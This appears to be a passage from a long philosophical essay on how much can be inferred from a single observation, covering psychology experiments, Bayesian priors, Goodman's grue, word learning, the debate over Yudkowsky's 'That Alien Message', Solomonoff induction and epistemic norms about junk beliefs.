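As one would expect, the estimates also depended on how much students thought body weight varied within the tribe. Those who thought it varied estimated on average that 53% of the men were obese, compared with 79% among the few who thought it was uniform. A larger sample clearly raised the estimates for obesity, but made little difference for properties that most students already expected to be uniform.

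People who generalise from one case rely on their beliefs about how much the group varies, but those beliefs may be wrong. Nisbett and colleagues describe an experiment by Quattrone and Jones in which students at Princeton and Rutgers watched a man make a choice, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music, and then guessed how 100 others had chosen. They generalised more from him when they thought he went to the other university. The psychologists suggest that students know how much their own classmates differ, but can easily imagine that outsiders are all alike. If so, someone who knows little about a group can generalise as confidently as someone who knows that it is uniform. A person who generalises from one case therefore needs some reason to think that the group is uniform, beyond never having noticed it vary.

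People can also forget that a brief experience is only a sample. In another of the experiments, students advised David, who was choosing between two colleges. His friends at a small college liked it, and his friends at an Ivy League university had many complaints. David spent a day at each and formed the opposite impression. Of the students who read this version, 74% recommended the Ivy League university, in effect trusting his one day over his friends' much longer experience. In another version, David chose what to see by dropping a pencil onto a list of classes and activities, and only 56% recommended the Ivy League university. Choosing at random made his evidence better, if anything, but it reminded the students that his day could easily have gone differently.

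One of the psychologists admits to a similar mistake. For a long time he believed that people exaggerated how much it rains in England, because it had drizzled only twice during the ten days he once spent in London.

### Rules that let one case settle the rest

Davies and Russell's *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987) describes a kind of background knowledge that turns a generalisation from one case into a valid deduction. Suppose Bob and John own the same model of 1982 Ford Mustang, in the same condition. If Bob's car is worth $3,500, John's probably is too. But if Bob's car is red, it doesn't follow that John's is. The two cars are just as similar in both inferences, so similarity can't explain why only the first is good. The number of cases can't explain it either, since someone who has examined one robin may conclude that other robins have legs longer than their beaks,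 but not that they have the same scratch on the beak.

Davies and Russell's explanation is that we know that a car's make, model, engine, age and condition determine its value. They call this a determination rule: if two things match in certain respects, they also match in another. In its simplest form it reads:

either every P is Q, or no P is Q

Given the rule that either every P is Q or no P is Q, a single P that is Q shows that every P is Q. The rule alone does not imply this conclusion. Davies and Russell insist on this requirement, because someone whose background knowledge already implied the conclusion would not need to look at the case.

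Suppose a traveller knows that nationality determines native language. If she hears one Brazilian speaking his native Portuguese, she can deduce that all Brazilians are native speakers of Portuguese. Davies and Russell describe a program that would reason this way. To find out what language Jack speaks, it looks for someone else of his nationality and finds Jill, who is also from the UK and speaks English. It ignores Giuseppe, who is the same sex and height as Jack but comes from Italy.

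The deduction is sound only if the rule is true, and this rule has exceptions. Davies and Russell leave out the Swiss, who have several languages, and some Brazilians grow up speaking Guarani. Strictly, then, the traveller can conclude only that most Brazilians probably speak Portuguese. If the first Brazilian she met had spoken Guarani, the same reasoning would have led her to a false conclusion about nearly everyone in the country.

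She must also have got the rule from somewhere. Davies and Russell, who had only begun to work on the question, suggest four sources. A person might deduce the rule from other things she knows, estimate it from individual cases, extract it from a set of specific rules (the French speak French, Italians speak Italian), or generalise from narrower determination rules. The traveller probably learned hers from people of many other nationalities, so her conclusion about Brazilians rests on a lot of evidence about people who are not Brazilian. The visitor who sees a car on the left has a better source for his rule. He knows that cars would crash if drivers each chose their own side, so he can deduce that a country needs one rule for everybody.

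*Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) offers a statistical counterpart to determination, called "uniformity", for groups whose members are mostly but not completely alike. Under uniformity, one case can make a generalisation probable without proving it.

### Drawing one marble

Suppose someone draws a black marble from a large bag of black and white marbles. How confident should she be that the next one will be black?

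Statisticians often describe what she believed about the bag beforehand with a Beta distribution, which has two numbers, a and b. She then reasons as if she had already drawn a black marbles and b white ones, though these need not be whole numbers. After she draws n marbles and finds them all black:

probability that the next is black = (a + n) ÷ (a + b + n)

Beta(0.1, 0.1) describes someone who thinks the bag is probably either almost all black or almost all white. Beta(10, 10) describes someone who thinks it is a fairly even mixture. Before the first draw, both consider black and white equally likely.

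| Black marbles drawn, with no white | Bag thought nearly uniform | Bag thought mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.995 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.92 |

She learns as much about the next marble by drawing one from the bag she thinks is nearly uniform as by drawing 100 from the bag she thinks is mixed. This example quantifies Mill's contrast between the chemist and the crows.

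The single marble supports a prediction about the next marble much better than it supports a claim about all of them. Even if she thinks the bag is nearly uniform, the probability that the next 100 marbles will all be black is only about 0.61. A few white marbles in the bag would hardly change the odds for the next draw, but at least one would probably turn up in 100 draws.

The woman at the window has lived in her house for years, so one more wet morning hardly changes what she believes about the climate. Suppose a newcomer knows that, averaged over all the towns in the region, streets are wet on 30% of mornings. If he expects each town to have a mixture of wet and dry mornings, as represented by a Beta(3, 7) prior, one wet morning raises his estimate for a morning next month from 30% to 36%. If he thought, much less realistically, that every town was either nearly always wet or nearly always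 dry, as represented by Beta(0.03, 0.07), the same wet morning would raise his estimate to 94%.

He might do better to look for moss on the roofs. Moss takes many damp days to grow, so one glance at it gives him evidence about many mornings.

### Learning what varies

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman used bags of marbles to show how someone could learn that a group is uniform. A person empties several bags from a stack and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white. If she then draws one black marble from a new bag, her experience of the other bags gives her reason to think that all the marbles in this one are black. Goodman called the belief that every bag in the stack is uniform in colour an overhypothesis.

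Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, built a statistical model that simultaneously learns what is in each bag and how much bags vary in general. To imitate Nisbett's island, they gave it data on 20 members of each of 20 invented tribes. Everyone in a tribe had the same skin colour, but between 10% and 40% of each tribe was obese. They then gave the model one brown, obese member of a new tribe. It estimated that 99% of the tribe was brown, but needed many more cases before it estimated that most were obese. A version that could not learn how much tribes vary estimated 75% for both traits. Since Kemp and colleagues invented the data, the result shows that people could learn these beliefs from experience, but not that Nisbett's students did.

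The model also shows that the experience needed must include more than one example of the same kind. Kemp and colleagues ran it on 64 marbles from single-coloured bags, varying the number of bags. Its confidence that bags are uniform in colour was highest with two marbles from each of 32 bags. One marble from each of 64 bags gave no evidence about uniformity, because no two marbles came from the same bag. Similarly, someone who had seen exactly one animal of each of 64 species would have no evidence about whether animals of the same species share a colour.

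An overhypothesis can also apply to something completely new. A child who has never heard a neigh can conclude from one horse that horses neigh, if she knows that animals of the same species tend to make the same sound. In a 2002 study by Linda Smith and colleagues, 17-month-olds spent eight weeks playing with objects from four made-up categories. The two objects in each category had the same shape but different colours and textures. When the children then saw a new object with a new name and had to pick another of the same kind from three choices, they chose the one with the same shape 70% of the time. Children of that age don't normally favour shape in this way.

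But the model's conclusions about bags depend on a more general assumption, which Kemp and colleagues built into it. They suggest adding further levels until the highest assumption is simple enough to be innate. Mill had a similar problem, because he thought every induction depends on nature being uniform in some respect. He thought people had learned this from experience too, by first discovering many particular regularities.

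### Green or grue?

Goodman also raised a problem that no amount of experience seems to solve. Call something "grue" if someone first examines it before the year 2100 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, so each one fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". The likelihood ratio is 1, and it would still be 1 after a million emeralds. Yet the first generalisation implies that emeralds not examined before 2100 are blue, and the second implies that they are green.

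Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" as artificial because its definition mentions a date, since whether it does depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2100, and otherwise green. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100, and otherwise bleen", so for them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a date.

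Goodman called properties that we can reasonably generalise, like green, "projectible". He thought they are projectible because people have often used words for them in successful predictions. This describes our practice well, but it is less clear why a long history of using a word should make the next prediction true. W. V. Quine preferred to say that green things belong to a natural kind and grue things don't. Davies and Russell point out that projectibility isn't enough to justify generalising from a single case, since "has a scratched beak" is as projectible as "has legs longer than its beak".

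Beliefs about variability don't remove the problem either. Everything we have seen fits the claim that gems of one kind are usually all grue or all bleen as well as it fits the claim that they usually share a colour, which someone might use to argue that all emeralds must be green. Kemp and colleagues' model avoids such rivals only because its designers specified which differences count as differences of colour.

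To learn about other cases from a single one, a person has to favour some patterns over others before she looks. Suppose there are three emeralds, each either green or blue, and she gives all eight possible combinations the same probability. She looks at the first emerald and it is green, which leaves four combinations. The second emerald is green in two of them, so the probability that it is green is still 50%, as it was before she looked. The same would happen with any number of emeralds, because treating all the combinations as equally likely amounts to assuming that one emerald's colour has nothing to do with another's.

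### One Dalmatian or three

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, make the same point about learning words. Suppose a child sees a Dalmatian and hears someone call it a "fep". The word might mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. It might even mean something that is a dog if first seen before next Monday and a cat if first seen later. If the child gave every possible meaning the same starting probability, she would do best to conclude that "fep" covered only the examples she had already seen, and she would never apply it to anything else. Xu and Tenenbaum therefore suppose that learners consider only fairly natural categories, and choose among them with what they call the size principle:

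probability of the examples = (1 ÷ number of things the word covers)ⁿ

Suppose that there are ten times as many dogs as Dalmatians, and that a child learning a new word initially thinks it is 20 times as likely to mean "dog" as "Dalmatian". If the examples are picked at random from the things the word names, each Dalmatian divides those odds by ten. After one Dalmatian, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of "dog". After three, they are 50 to 1 in favour of "Dalmatian". The word could still mean "dog", but then it would be a suspicious coincidence that all three examples were Dalmatians.

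In the first experiment, 22 adults saw photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles labelled with new words, and chose which other pictures each word applied to. After one example, such as a Dalmatian, they extended the word to 96% of the closest matches (other Dalmatians), 76% of the things in the same everyday category (other dogs) and 9% of those in the wider category (other animals). They generalised less widely after three Dalmatians, or three equally similar vegetables or vehicles, when the figures were 95%, 16% and 1%.

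Three- and four-year-olds did something similar in an experiment where some heard the experimenter name one object three times and others heard her name three similar objects once each. The children who saw one object extended the word to 40% of the things in the same everyday category, while those who saw three extended it to 6%. Both groups heard the word equally often, so the difference came from the number of objects.

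The size principle assumes that the examples are independent, random picks from everything the word covers. Examples seen in a single glance often don't meet this condition. If the woman sees a man walking three Dalmatians and hears him call them "feps", the dogs' shared breed reflects one owner's taste, and the word might easily cover poodles too.

Later studies have mostly confirmed the effect in adults. Spencer and colleagues (2011) reported that it depended on whether the examples appeared together or one after another, but Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) found it either way, and so did Lewis and Frank (2018), who ran 12 online experiments. However, Lewis and Frank also found that the order of the trials mattered. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026), which reanalyses their data from 520 people, reports that the effect disappeared or reversed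 when the three-example trials came first. Xu and Tenenbaum's adults always saw the one-example trials first, so they may have taken the extra Dalmatians as a hint that the experimenter now meant something narrower. This can't explain the children's results, because each child saw only one kind of trial.

### Machines that learn from one example

In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published a program that learned handwritten characters from one example each. Given a single character from an unfamiliar alphabet, it had to pick out the same character from 20 drawn by someone else. Its error rate was 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people. But the program had already been trained on 30 other alphabets, from which it had learned how people build characters out of strokes and how much two drawings of the same character tend to differ. Like the person with the stack of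 bags, it could infer a lot from one case because it had already learned how such cases vary.

This was impressive in 2015 but is now mainly of historical interest. Current general-purpose models, trained on enormous collections of text and images, can often learn a new category from one example in a prompt, without a program designed for the task. Researchers are also asking whether such systems generalise as people do. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) applies to language models the question that Xu and Tenenbaum asked about people and Dalmatians. A model that learns a category from one picture still draws on the vast number of pictures in its training data, which is very different from working out the laws of physics from a few frames of video.

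## Finding the upper limit on what one observation can show

In the 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam. This reasoner is far more capable than any human and updates its beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule. Yudkowsky claims that by the third frame it would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. It might rank the theory below Newton's, but the theory would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". If the first frame showed a bent blade of grass, it might think of the theory from that frame alone.

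Yudkowsky's reasons are that the laws of physics are not very complicated and that people use only a tiny part of the information from their senses. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied that the claim is wrong, or at least misleading. They disagree more about how much of the information in the frames concerns gravity than about how much information the frames hold.

### What one bit can do

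Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit. One more bit of data, he says, cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose that hypotheses with a total probability of p predict "yes" and all the others predict "no". A "yes", which has probability p, eliminates the 1 − p that predicted "no". A "no", which has probability 1 − p, eliminates the other p. On average, then:

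expected probability eliminated = p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

Let p be the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes". The share of probability that the answer is expected to eliminate is largest when p is one half, and it is then one half. The answer to a lopsided question can occasionally eliminate far more. If p is 0.001, a "yes" eliminates 99.9% of the probability, but it is so unlikely that the expected share is only 0.2%.

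The general limit follows from Bayes' rule. Observing x multiplies the probability of a hypothesis by P(x, given the hypothesis) ÷ P(x). The top of that fraction cannot exceed 1, so:

new probability ÷ old probability ≤ 1 ÷ P(x)

A hypothesis can therefore gain a lot only from an observation that was improbable beforehand. Information theory counts each doubling of a probability as one bit. Taking logarithms to base 2, and averaging over everything the agent might observe, gives:

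expected information about the hypothesis ≤ expected value of log₂(1 ÷ P(x)) ≤ number of bits in the observation

The middle quantity is the entropy of the observation. An image file of n bits can take 2ⁿ forms, and its entropy reaches n bits only if all of them are equally likely. If the agent could have predicted some parts of the image from others, the entropy is lower. For the same reason, a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed copy, a limit Yudkowsky also mentions. He adds that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

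### A limit that rarely matters

The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. Picking out one of them takes about 27 bits, since 27 halvings reduce 134 million possibilities to one. A one-megabyte photograph holds 8 million bits, more than enough to encode where it was taken, and AI systems can locate many photographs.

The laws of physics would fit too. Suppose general relativity takes a kilobyte to write down, and the superintelligence therefore gives it a prior probability of 1 in 2⁸⁰⁰⁰. Raising that probability to one half would take about 8,000 bits, a thousandth of what the photograph holds. Yudkowsky is right that a limit can exist and still be far above anything people achieve.

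How much an observation can show usually depends on how many of its bits bear on the question. When the woman saw the wet street, the odds of rain against the cleaning lorry rose from 6:1 to 6.3:1, a gain of 0.08 bits from a view that would take millions of bits to record. Seeing the roofs gave her 5.6 bits. In titotal's example, a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on would reveal little more than the camera of an old Game Boy.

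In the extreme case, two hypotheses predict the same image. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so seeing the image doesn't change the odds between them. A more intelligent agent is better at thinking of hypotheses and working out what each one predicts, but it still can't use the image to tell these two apart.

### Three frames of a falling apple

A webcam that records 30 frames a second takes one every 0.033 seconds. Let y₀, y₁ and y₂ be the distances the apple has fallen by three successive frames. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *QuantiPhy*, a test of how well AI models measure motion in videos, give the standard formula:

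acceleration ≈ (y₂ − 2y₁ + y₀) ÷ (time between frames)²

The top of the fraction, called the second difference, is how much further the apple falls in the second interval than in the first. On Earth it is 9.81 ÷ 900 metres, or 10.9 mm. If each measured position has an independent error of about 1 mm, the errors combine to √(1 + 4 + 1), or about 2.4 mm, because the middle position counts twice. That is 22% of the second difference. The superintelligence could tell the Earth's gravity from the Moon's, but could hardly tell it from Venus's, which is about 10% weaker.

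Three frames also can't show whether the acceleration was constant. A starting height, a starting speed and an acceleration are three unknowns, so some constant acceleration fits any three heights exactly, even those of a flying bird. A fourth frame allows a weak test. The combined error is then 4.5 mm, so the acceleration would have to change by 41% from one frame to the next for the change to equal the typical error. Watching for longer makes the estimate of the acceleration much more precise. With three frames a tenth of a second apart, the second difference is 98 mm and the error in the acceleration falls to 2.5%.

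All this assumes that the superintelligence can convert pixels into millimetres. *SceneRuler* (He, Kang et al., 2026) points out that multiplying every length, speed and acceleration in a scene by the same number leaves the image unchanged. An apple 80 mm wide that falls from rest on Earth looks the same as a 13 mm model of an apple that falls from rest on the Moon, if the camera is proportionally closer. One known size, speed or acceleration settles the scale. Someone who knows either the size of the apple or the strength of gravity can work out the other, but a newcomer to the universe knows neither.

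It may not know the time between frames either. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, avoided both problems when they tested AI systems that generate video. They had the systems produce clips of two identical balls falling from different heights, and compared the times each took to land:

t₁² ÷ t₂² = h₁ ÷ h₂

On any planet without air, a ball that falls from four times the height takes twice as long. This ratio doesn't depend on the units of length and time or on the strength of gravity. Most of the systems broke this rule, despite being trained on vast amounts of video. A newcomer could discover the rule from a suitable clip without knowing the size of anything, though it still wouldn't know the strength of gravity.

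A good answer to a question about a video is also poor evidence that the information came from the frames. On part of their test, Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5.1 one known size, speed or acceleration along with each video, and it scored 56 out of 100. Without the video, it still scored 39. When they kept the video but multiplied the known quantity by factors from 0.001 to 700, which changed the correct answer in proportion, it scored 15. The model had apparently relied on what such objects are usually like. A newer system by He and colleagues separately reports whether the video and the given facts are enough to determine the answer. By the system's own test, they were enough for only 47 of 158 questions.

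### What the frames leave open

Suppose the superintelligence has a better camera, with a ruler in view, and is sure that the apple is accelerating downwards at 9.81 metres per second squared. titotal's main objection is that this is still not evidence that masses attract each other. The camera could be in a spaceship accelerating upwards. The ground could exert a constant force on everything, the force could depend on some unseen property like electric charge, or objects might accelerate unless something stops them. Newton's explanation would seem extravagant to someone who had never heard of planets, because it requires something outside the picture with about 10²⁵ times the mass of the apple and with its centre millions of times further away than anything in view.

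The objects in view do not visibly attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which accelerates each at 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. titotal's figure for the acceleration is about ten times too small, but his argument still holds. Over three frames, each apple would move less than a thousandth of the width of a hydrogen atom. A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder than the other apple pulls it. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in the 1790s, but titotal notes that he needed a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

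If the superintelligence settled on mutual attraction anyway, it could not tell how the force weakens with distance. Under Newton's inverse-square law, gravity is about three parts in ten million stronger at the bottom of a one-metre fall than at the top. Under an inverse-cube law, it would be about five parts in ten million stronger.

Choosing between Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity is harder still. Near the Earth, their predictions for a falling apple differ by roughly one part in a billion, which changes the second difference by about 10⁻¹¹ metres. With errors of 1 mm in each position, the superintelligence would have to average about 50 quadrillion drops to make the typical error that small. Physicists found early evidence for general relativity in the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight by the Sun.

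The blade of grass adds little, because how far it bends depends on its weight and stiffness, and the picture shows neither. titotal illustrated his article with pictures of an apple and some grass, and invited readers to consider how anyone could deduce general relativity from them. He admits that both pictures came from computer graphics projects that used neither Einstein's theory nor Newton's. Simulating a falling apple requires only a rule that unsupported things accelerate downwards. If the superintelligence thinks it may be watching a simulation, it has even less reason to look for a deeper law.

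### Considering a theory and believing it

Yudkowsky's defenders have a good reply to much of this. titotal takes him to mean that the superintelligence would find Newton's theory highly probable after three frames, and general relativity fairly probable after one frame of an apple and one of grass. Yudkowsky says only that it would consider general relativity. A theory can be worth considering when its probability is one in a thousand, or far less for a mind that can consider millions of theories at once.

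The table gives invented figures for a superintelligence that initially assigns only 1% of its probability to hypotheses that predict what it then sees.

| Hypothesis | Before the frames | After the frames |
|---|---|---|
| General relativity | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Newtonian gravity | 0.02% | 2% |
| Others that predict the same frames | 0.979% | 97.9% |
| Others that predict different frames | 99% | 0% |

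The frames make general relativity 100 times as probable, a gain of 6.6 bits, by eliminating hypotheses that predicted the apple would behave differently. That might be enough to bring the theory to the superintelligence's attention. But Newton's theory is still 20 times as probable as general relativity, the same ratio as before. More frames of the same kind can't raise general relativity above 0.1% unless some of its remaining rivals predict those frames less well than it does.

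Defenders can also dispute the starting figures. A mind that found curved geometry as natural as flat geometry might find general relativity no more complicated than Newton's theory. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry decades before Einstein used it. The example of the accelerating spaceship may even support the defenders, because Einstein built his theory on the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects in a small enough room. A reasoner that noticed it could not tell the two apart would have found one of his starting points.

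Real frames also show more than the path of the apple. Shadows, reflections and coloured fringes at the edges of things are evidence about light, and Einstein's work on relativity began with questions about light. titotal doubts that the superintelligence would learn much from this evidence. Even if it could recover the full spectrum of the light from the camera's red, green and blue values, it would have to know about temperature to interpret that spectrum. This seems to me the most open part of the dispute, because nobody has worked out how much physics an ideal reasoner could extract from the light in an ordinary picture.

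The weaker reading makes the claim much easier to believe, but also less relevant to what frames can show. A superintelligence might think of general relativity while doing pure mathematics, without a camera. If that were why it was considering the theory by the third frame, this would reflect its intelligence rather than anything it had learned from the apple.

### A message that people decoded

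In 2022, members of the internet forum LessWrong tried a small version of the story. *contest an alien message* gave them a file with no explanation and about two weeks to describe the process that had produced it. According to *alien message contest solution*, they needed two days. The file held 2,095 numbers, or about 134,000 bits. Each number after the first three came from earlier ones by multiplying two of them and adding one, subtracting one from the other, or halving any that had grown too large. One participant posted a program of fewer than 20 lines that reproduced the file exactly.

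This was an impressive inference from one observation, but the organiser concluded that the puzzle had been too easy. The numbers were in a standard computer format, which some participants thought was against the spirit of the contest. The file also recorded every step of the process, whereas a photograph records a tiny part of what happens around the camera. The solvers could be confident because a short program that gets 134,000 bits right is very unlikely to do so by luck. Nobody could check a theory of gravity against three frames in that way, because too many other short rules would also fit them.

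### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky's standard of perfect reasoning is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It turns a preference for short programs into a rule for setting prior probabilities. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains it for strings of zeros and ones, into which one can translate any observation. Each hypothesis is a program that prints such a string, and the prior weight of a string is:

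the sum of 2^(−length in bits) over the shortest programs whose output begins with that string

Here "shortest" means that no program in the sum is just another program with unnecessary code added to the end. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. Suppose an agent has seen ten zeros. A 100-bit program prints zeros for ever, and a 110-bit program prints ten zeros and then ones. Both fit the data, but the first has 1,024 (2¹⁰) times the weight of the second, so it contributes far more to the agent's prediction of the next digit.

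No computer can carry out this procedure in full. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, adapts an argument by Hilary Putnam to prove that no computable method of prediction can learn every computable pattern. For any such method, one can write a program that runs it to predict each digit in turn, then prints a digit to which the method gave a probability of no more than 50%. The resulting sequence is computable, but the method never learns to predict it. Solomonoff's method avoids this problem only because no program can run it. Sterkenburg adds that even this method assumes that nature follows some computable pattern, which nobody knows to be true.

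The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Neth points out that in a language with suitable basic operations, "all emeralds are grue" could be shorter than "all emeralds are green". The usual reply is that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. If 1,000 bits of code can translate between two languages, the weights the languages give to any string differ by a factor of at most about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and enough evidence can outweigh that difference.

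Newton's and Einstein's theories predict practically the same three frames of video, so even though the frames hold millions of bits, they do almost nothing to outweigh a difference in the theories' priors. That difference could be a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in favor of either theory. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports that averaging over all universal languages leads back to the same class of priors, so mixing the languages doesn't solve the problem. Solomonoff's method can be used only through computable approximations, and Neth raises the further difficulty that agents who use these may not come to agree even with unlimited data.

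A program that reproduces the frames must describe the camera, the lighting and the apple as well as the law of motion. It must also include a planet if its law is that all masses attract each other, but not if its law is that things accelerate downwards at a fixed rate. For three frames of one apple, the cruder fixed-rate law probably makes the whole program shorter, and an ideal reasoner with no other data would then favour it.

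More data would improve the reasoner's predictions but would not necessarily lead it to the right law. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested an AI model, small by current standards, that had learned to predict the paths of planets accurately. After further training to predict the forces on the planets, the model gave answers that implied a nonsensical law of gravitation, and a different law for different parts of the data. A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), notes that the forces did not emerge even with 20 billion tokens, or units, of training data, and connects what such models learn to their inductive biases, or built-in preferences for some patterns over others.

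*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) offers a practical way to reduce the dependence on language by putting everything the agent already knows in front of the new data and treating the whole as one long string. With enough scientific knowledge at the front, the choice of language should hardly affect the agent's predictions. This is much closer to the position of a real AI system, which would have learned a great deal of physics before seeing an apple. Such a system could well be confident of general relativity by the third frame, but it would already have been just as confident before seeing any frames.

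## Choosing which conclusions to draw

The woman at the window could spend days drawing conclusions from one glance. Suppose she has learned 20 separate facts about the street and is 99.9% sure of each. She can combine them in 1,048,555 ways, and even the longest combination is at least 98% probable. Forming them all at one a second would take her 12 days. She could also list things she did not see. Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, describes passing someone who is walking a cute dog. Friedman could go on to learn that this person was not walking a peacock, a polar bear, an earthworm or a glass of orange juice.

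These conclusions are very well supported, but hardly anyone would bother to draw them. An agent therefore needs a way to choose among the conclusions it is entitled to draw.

### Clutter

Gilbert Harman gave the best-known rule for this in 1986: "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) explains that he used it against the view that people ought to believe everything that follows logically from their beliefs. That view is more demanding than closure, which justifies the woman in believing her million combinations of facts but doesn't require her to believe them.

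Harman (1984) had already pointed out that rules of logic have no exceptions, whereas the corresponding rules of reasoning do. If the woman believes that the street is wet, and that the roofs are wet whenever the street is, it follows that the roofs are wet. But if she looks up and sees dry roofs, she should give up one of her premises. Even when the premises are fine, the conclusion may be too trivial to bother with.

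Harman's rule applies only to explicit beliefs. The woman has presumably never had the thought that Django is not a polar bear, but she would say so at once if asked. In Harman's terms, she believes it implicitly, and a person can have any number of implicit beliefs without cluttering her mind.

The harm that clutter does is less obvious. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues doubt that people are short of storage space, and think the more likely problem is that useless beliefs would slow the retrieval of useful ones. Douven has questioned whether believing more things is a burden at all. The time spent *forming* the beliefs is a clearer drawback, as the example of the woman's 12 days shows.

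In *Harman's hardness arguments*, Millgram (1991) criticises a pattern of reasoning he finds in Harman's book, which infers that one method of revising beliefs must be the rational one because the competing method is too hard. The same caution applies here. Nobody can believe everything their beliefs entail, which is a good reason to deny that anybody must, but it doesn't show which consequences a person should pick.

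### Junk beliefs

In 2018 Jane Friedman proposed that the person's interests should decide. On Balcerak Jackson and colleagues' account of her view, a question is junk for someone at a given time if having beliefs or knowledge about it would serve none of her interests at that time. A proposition is junk if the question whether it is true is junk. Her principle is then:

if p is junk for a person at a time, she must not believe p at that time

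Because the definition starts from questions, either "it rained" and "it didn't rain" are both junk or neither is. The woman's interests can give her a reason to find out whether it rained, but they can't favour one answer, so the principle doesn't permit wishful thinking.

The ban on junk beliefs conflicts with a view most epistemologists accept, that excellent evidence for a proposition permits a person to believe it. People often have excellent evidence for junk. The woman can see clearly that the third parked car has a cleaner bumper than the fourth, but she has no interest in bumpers. If she must not form this belief, then her excellent evidence does not permit it. Friedman concludes that evidence alone can neither require nor permit belief, and that any genuine rule about what to believe must also mention interests. She also considers a milder version, on which purely evidential rules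 survive but the ban on junk regularly overrides them.

The principle is hard to accept as a rule about which beliefs to keep. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues describe someone who knows that one burner on her stove runs a little hot, and a few years later moves to a home with a different stove. Her belief about the old burner is now junk, but she is not at fault for still having it. They therefore treat the principle as a rule about forming beliefs.

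### Counting windows

Friedman's 2020 paper reaches a related conflict in a different way. Someone in the window business needs to know by the end of the day how many windows the Chrysler Building has, so she stands outside Grand Central Station and counts for an hour. She could learn a great deal about the crowds passing by, or work out whether she has jogged more than 10,000 miles in her life, but if she does much of this, she will lose count.

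Friedman considers two rules. Anyone who wants to answer a question ought to take the necessary means to answering it, and anyone who is in a position to know something is permitted to come to know it. For this hour, the counter has to ignore most of the crowd to answer her question. The first rule therefore forbids her to learn all about the crowd, which the second rule permits.

If the rule about counting were merely practical, it couldn't conflict with a rule about knowledge. Friedman replies that it has a good claim to be epistemic too, because it tells people how to get from ignorance to knowledge. The contradiction might instead be avoided by reading "permitted" more modestly. A driving licence permits someone to drive, but that doesn't make now a good time to drive. Similarly, the counter's evidence may permit a belief about the crowd in the sense that the belief would not rest on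 poor grounds. This reading seems to remove the contradiction, though it concedes Friedman's main point, that a theory of evidence leaves out much of what a good inquirer has to decide.

Another of her papers gives an example that is closer to a single glance, and Balcerak Jackson and colleagues discuss it. You look at a cup on your desk and see that your lucky pencil is in it. In the same look you also see the angle of the pencil, what else is in the cup and where the cup stands. If the aim of forming beliefs were to know as much as possible, you should have formed a much more detailed belief. But hardly anyone would say you had done anything wrong by believing only that the pencil is in the cup.

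### The neighbour's umbrella

Balcerak Jackson and colleagues think Friedman's principle gives interests the wrong role. Suppose you believe, on very good evidence, that it will rain, and that if it rains your neighbour will take an umbrella to work. You don't care what your neighbour carries, but the question comes up anyway, perhaps because another neighbour keeps asking or because your mind wanders while you walk the dog. The answer is obvious, and surely you may conclude that your neighbour will take an umbrella, but Friedman's principle forbids it.

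Her defender could say that asking yourself a question is enough to give you an interest in it, so the question is no longer junk. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues accept this use of the word "interest". But then the principle never prohibits answering a question that anyone has considered, and practical interests no longer affect what people may believe.

They also consider two readings of the "must". On the narrow reading, if something is junk for you, you must not come to believe it. On the wide reading, you must not both find it junk and come to believe it. The wide reading lets you draw the conclusion about your neighbour's umbrella, provided you first become interested in the umbrella. That is an odd thing to require of someone who only wants to respect her evidence.

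"How Much Can Justifiably Be Inferred from a Single Perceptual Episode" proposes that interests govern which questions to *ask*. If a question is junk for you, you ought not to ask it or spend time considering it, but once it has come up, you may answer it as your evidence indicates. The paper uses "ought" because it is weaker than "must". Someone employed to inquire would get a bad performance review for pursuing junk questions, but might not deserve to lose the job.

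This fits the woman counting at Grand Central. Before she could judge that more people were leaving the station than entering it, she had to raise the question, look away from the building and watch the doors. She had already lost her place by the time she formed the belief, and forming it took almost no effort. It also fits an example in which instructions for finding a large sum of money are scattered through a library's only copy of a book of bird trivia. Anyone who reads the book to find the money will pick up useless facts about birds, and there is nothing wrong with that, but it would be a mistake to stop and wonder whether barnacle geese lay more eggs than northern shovelers.

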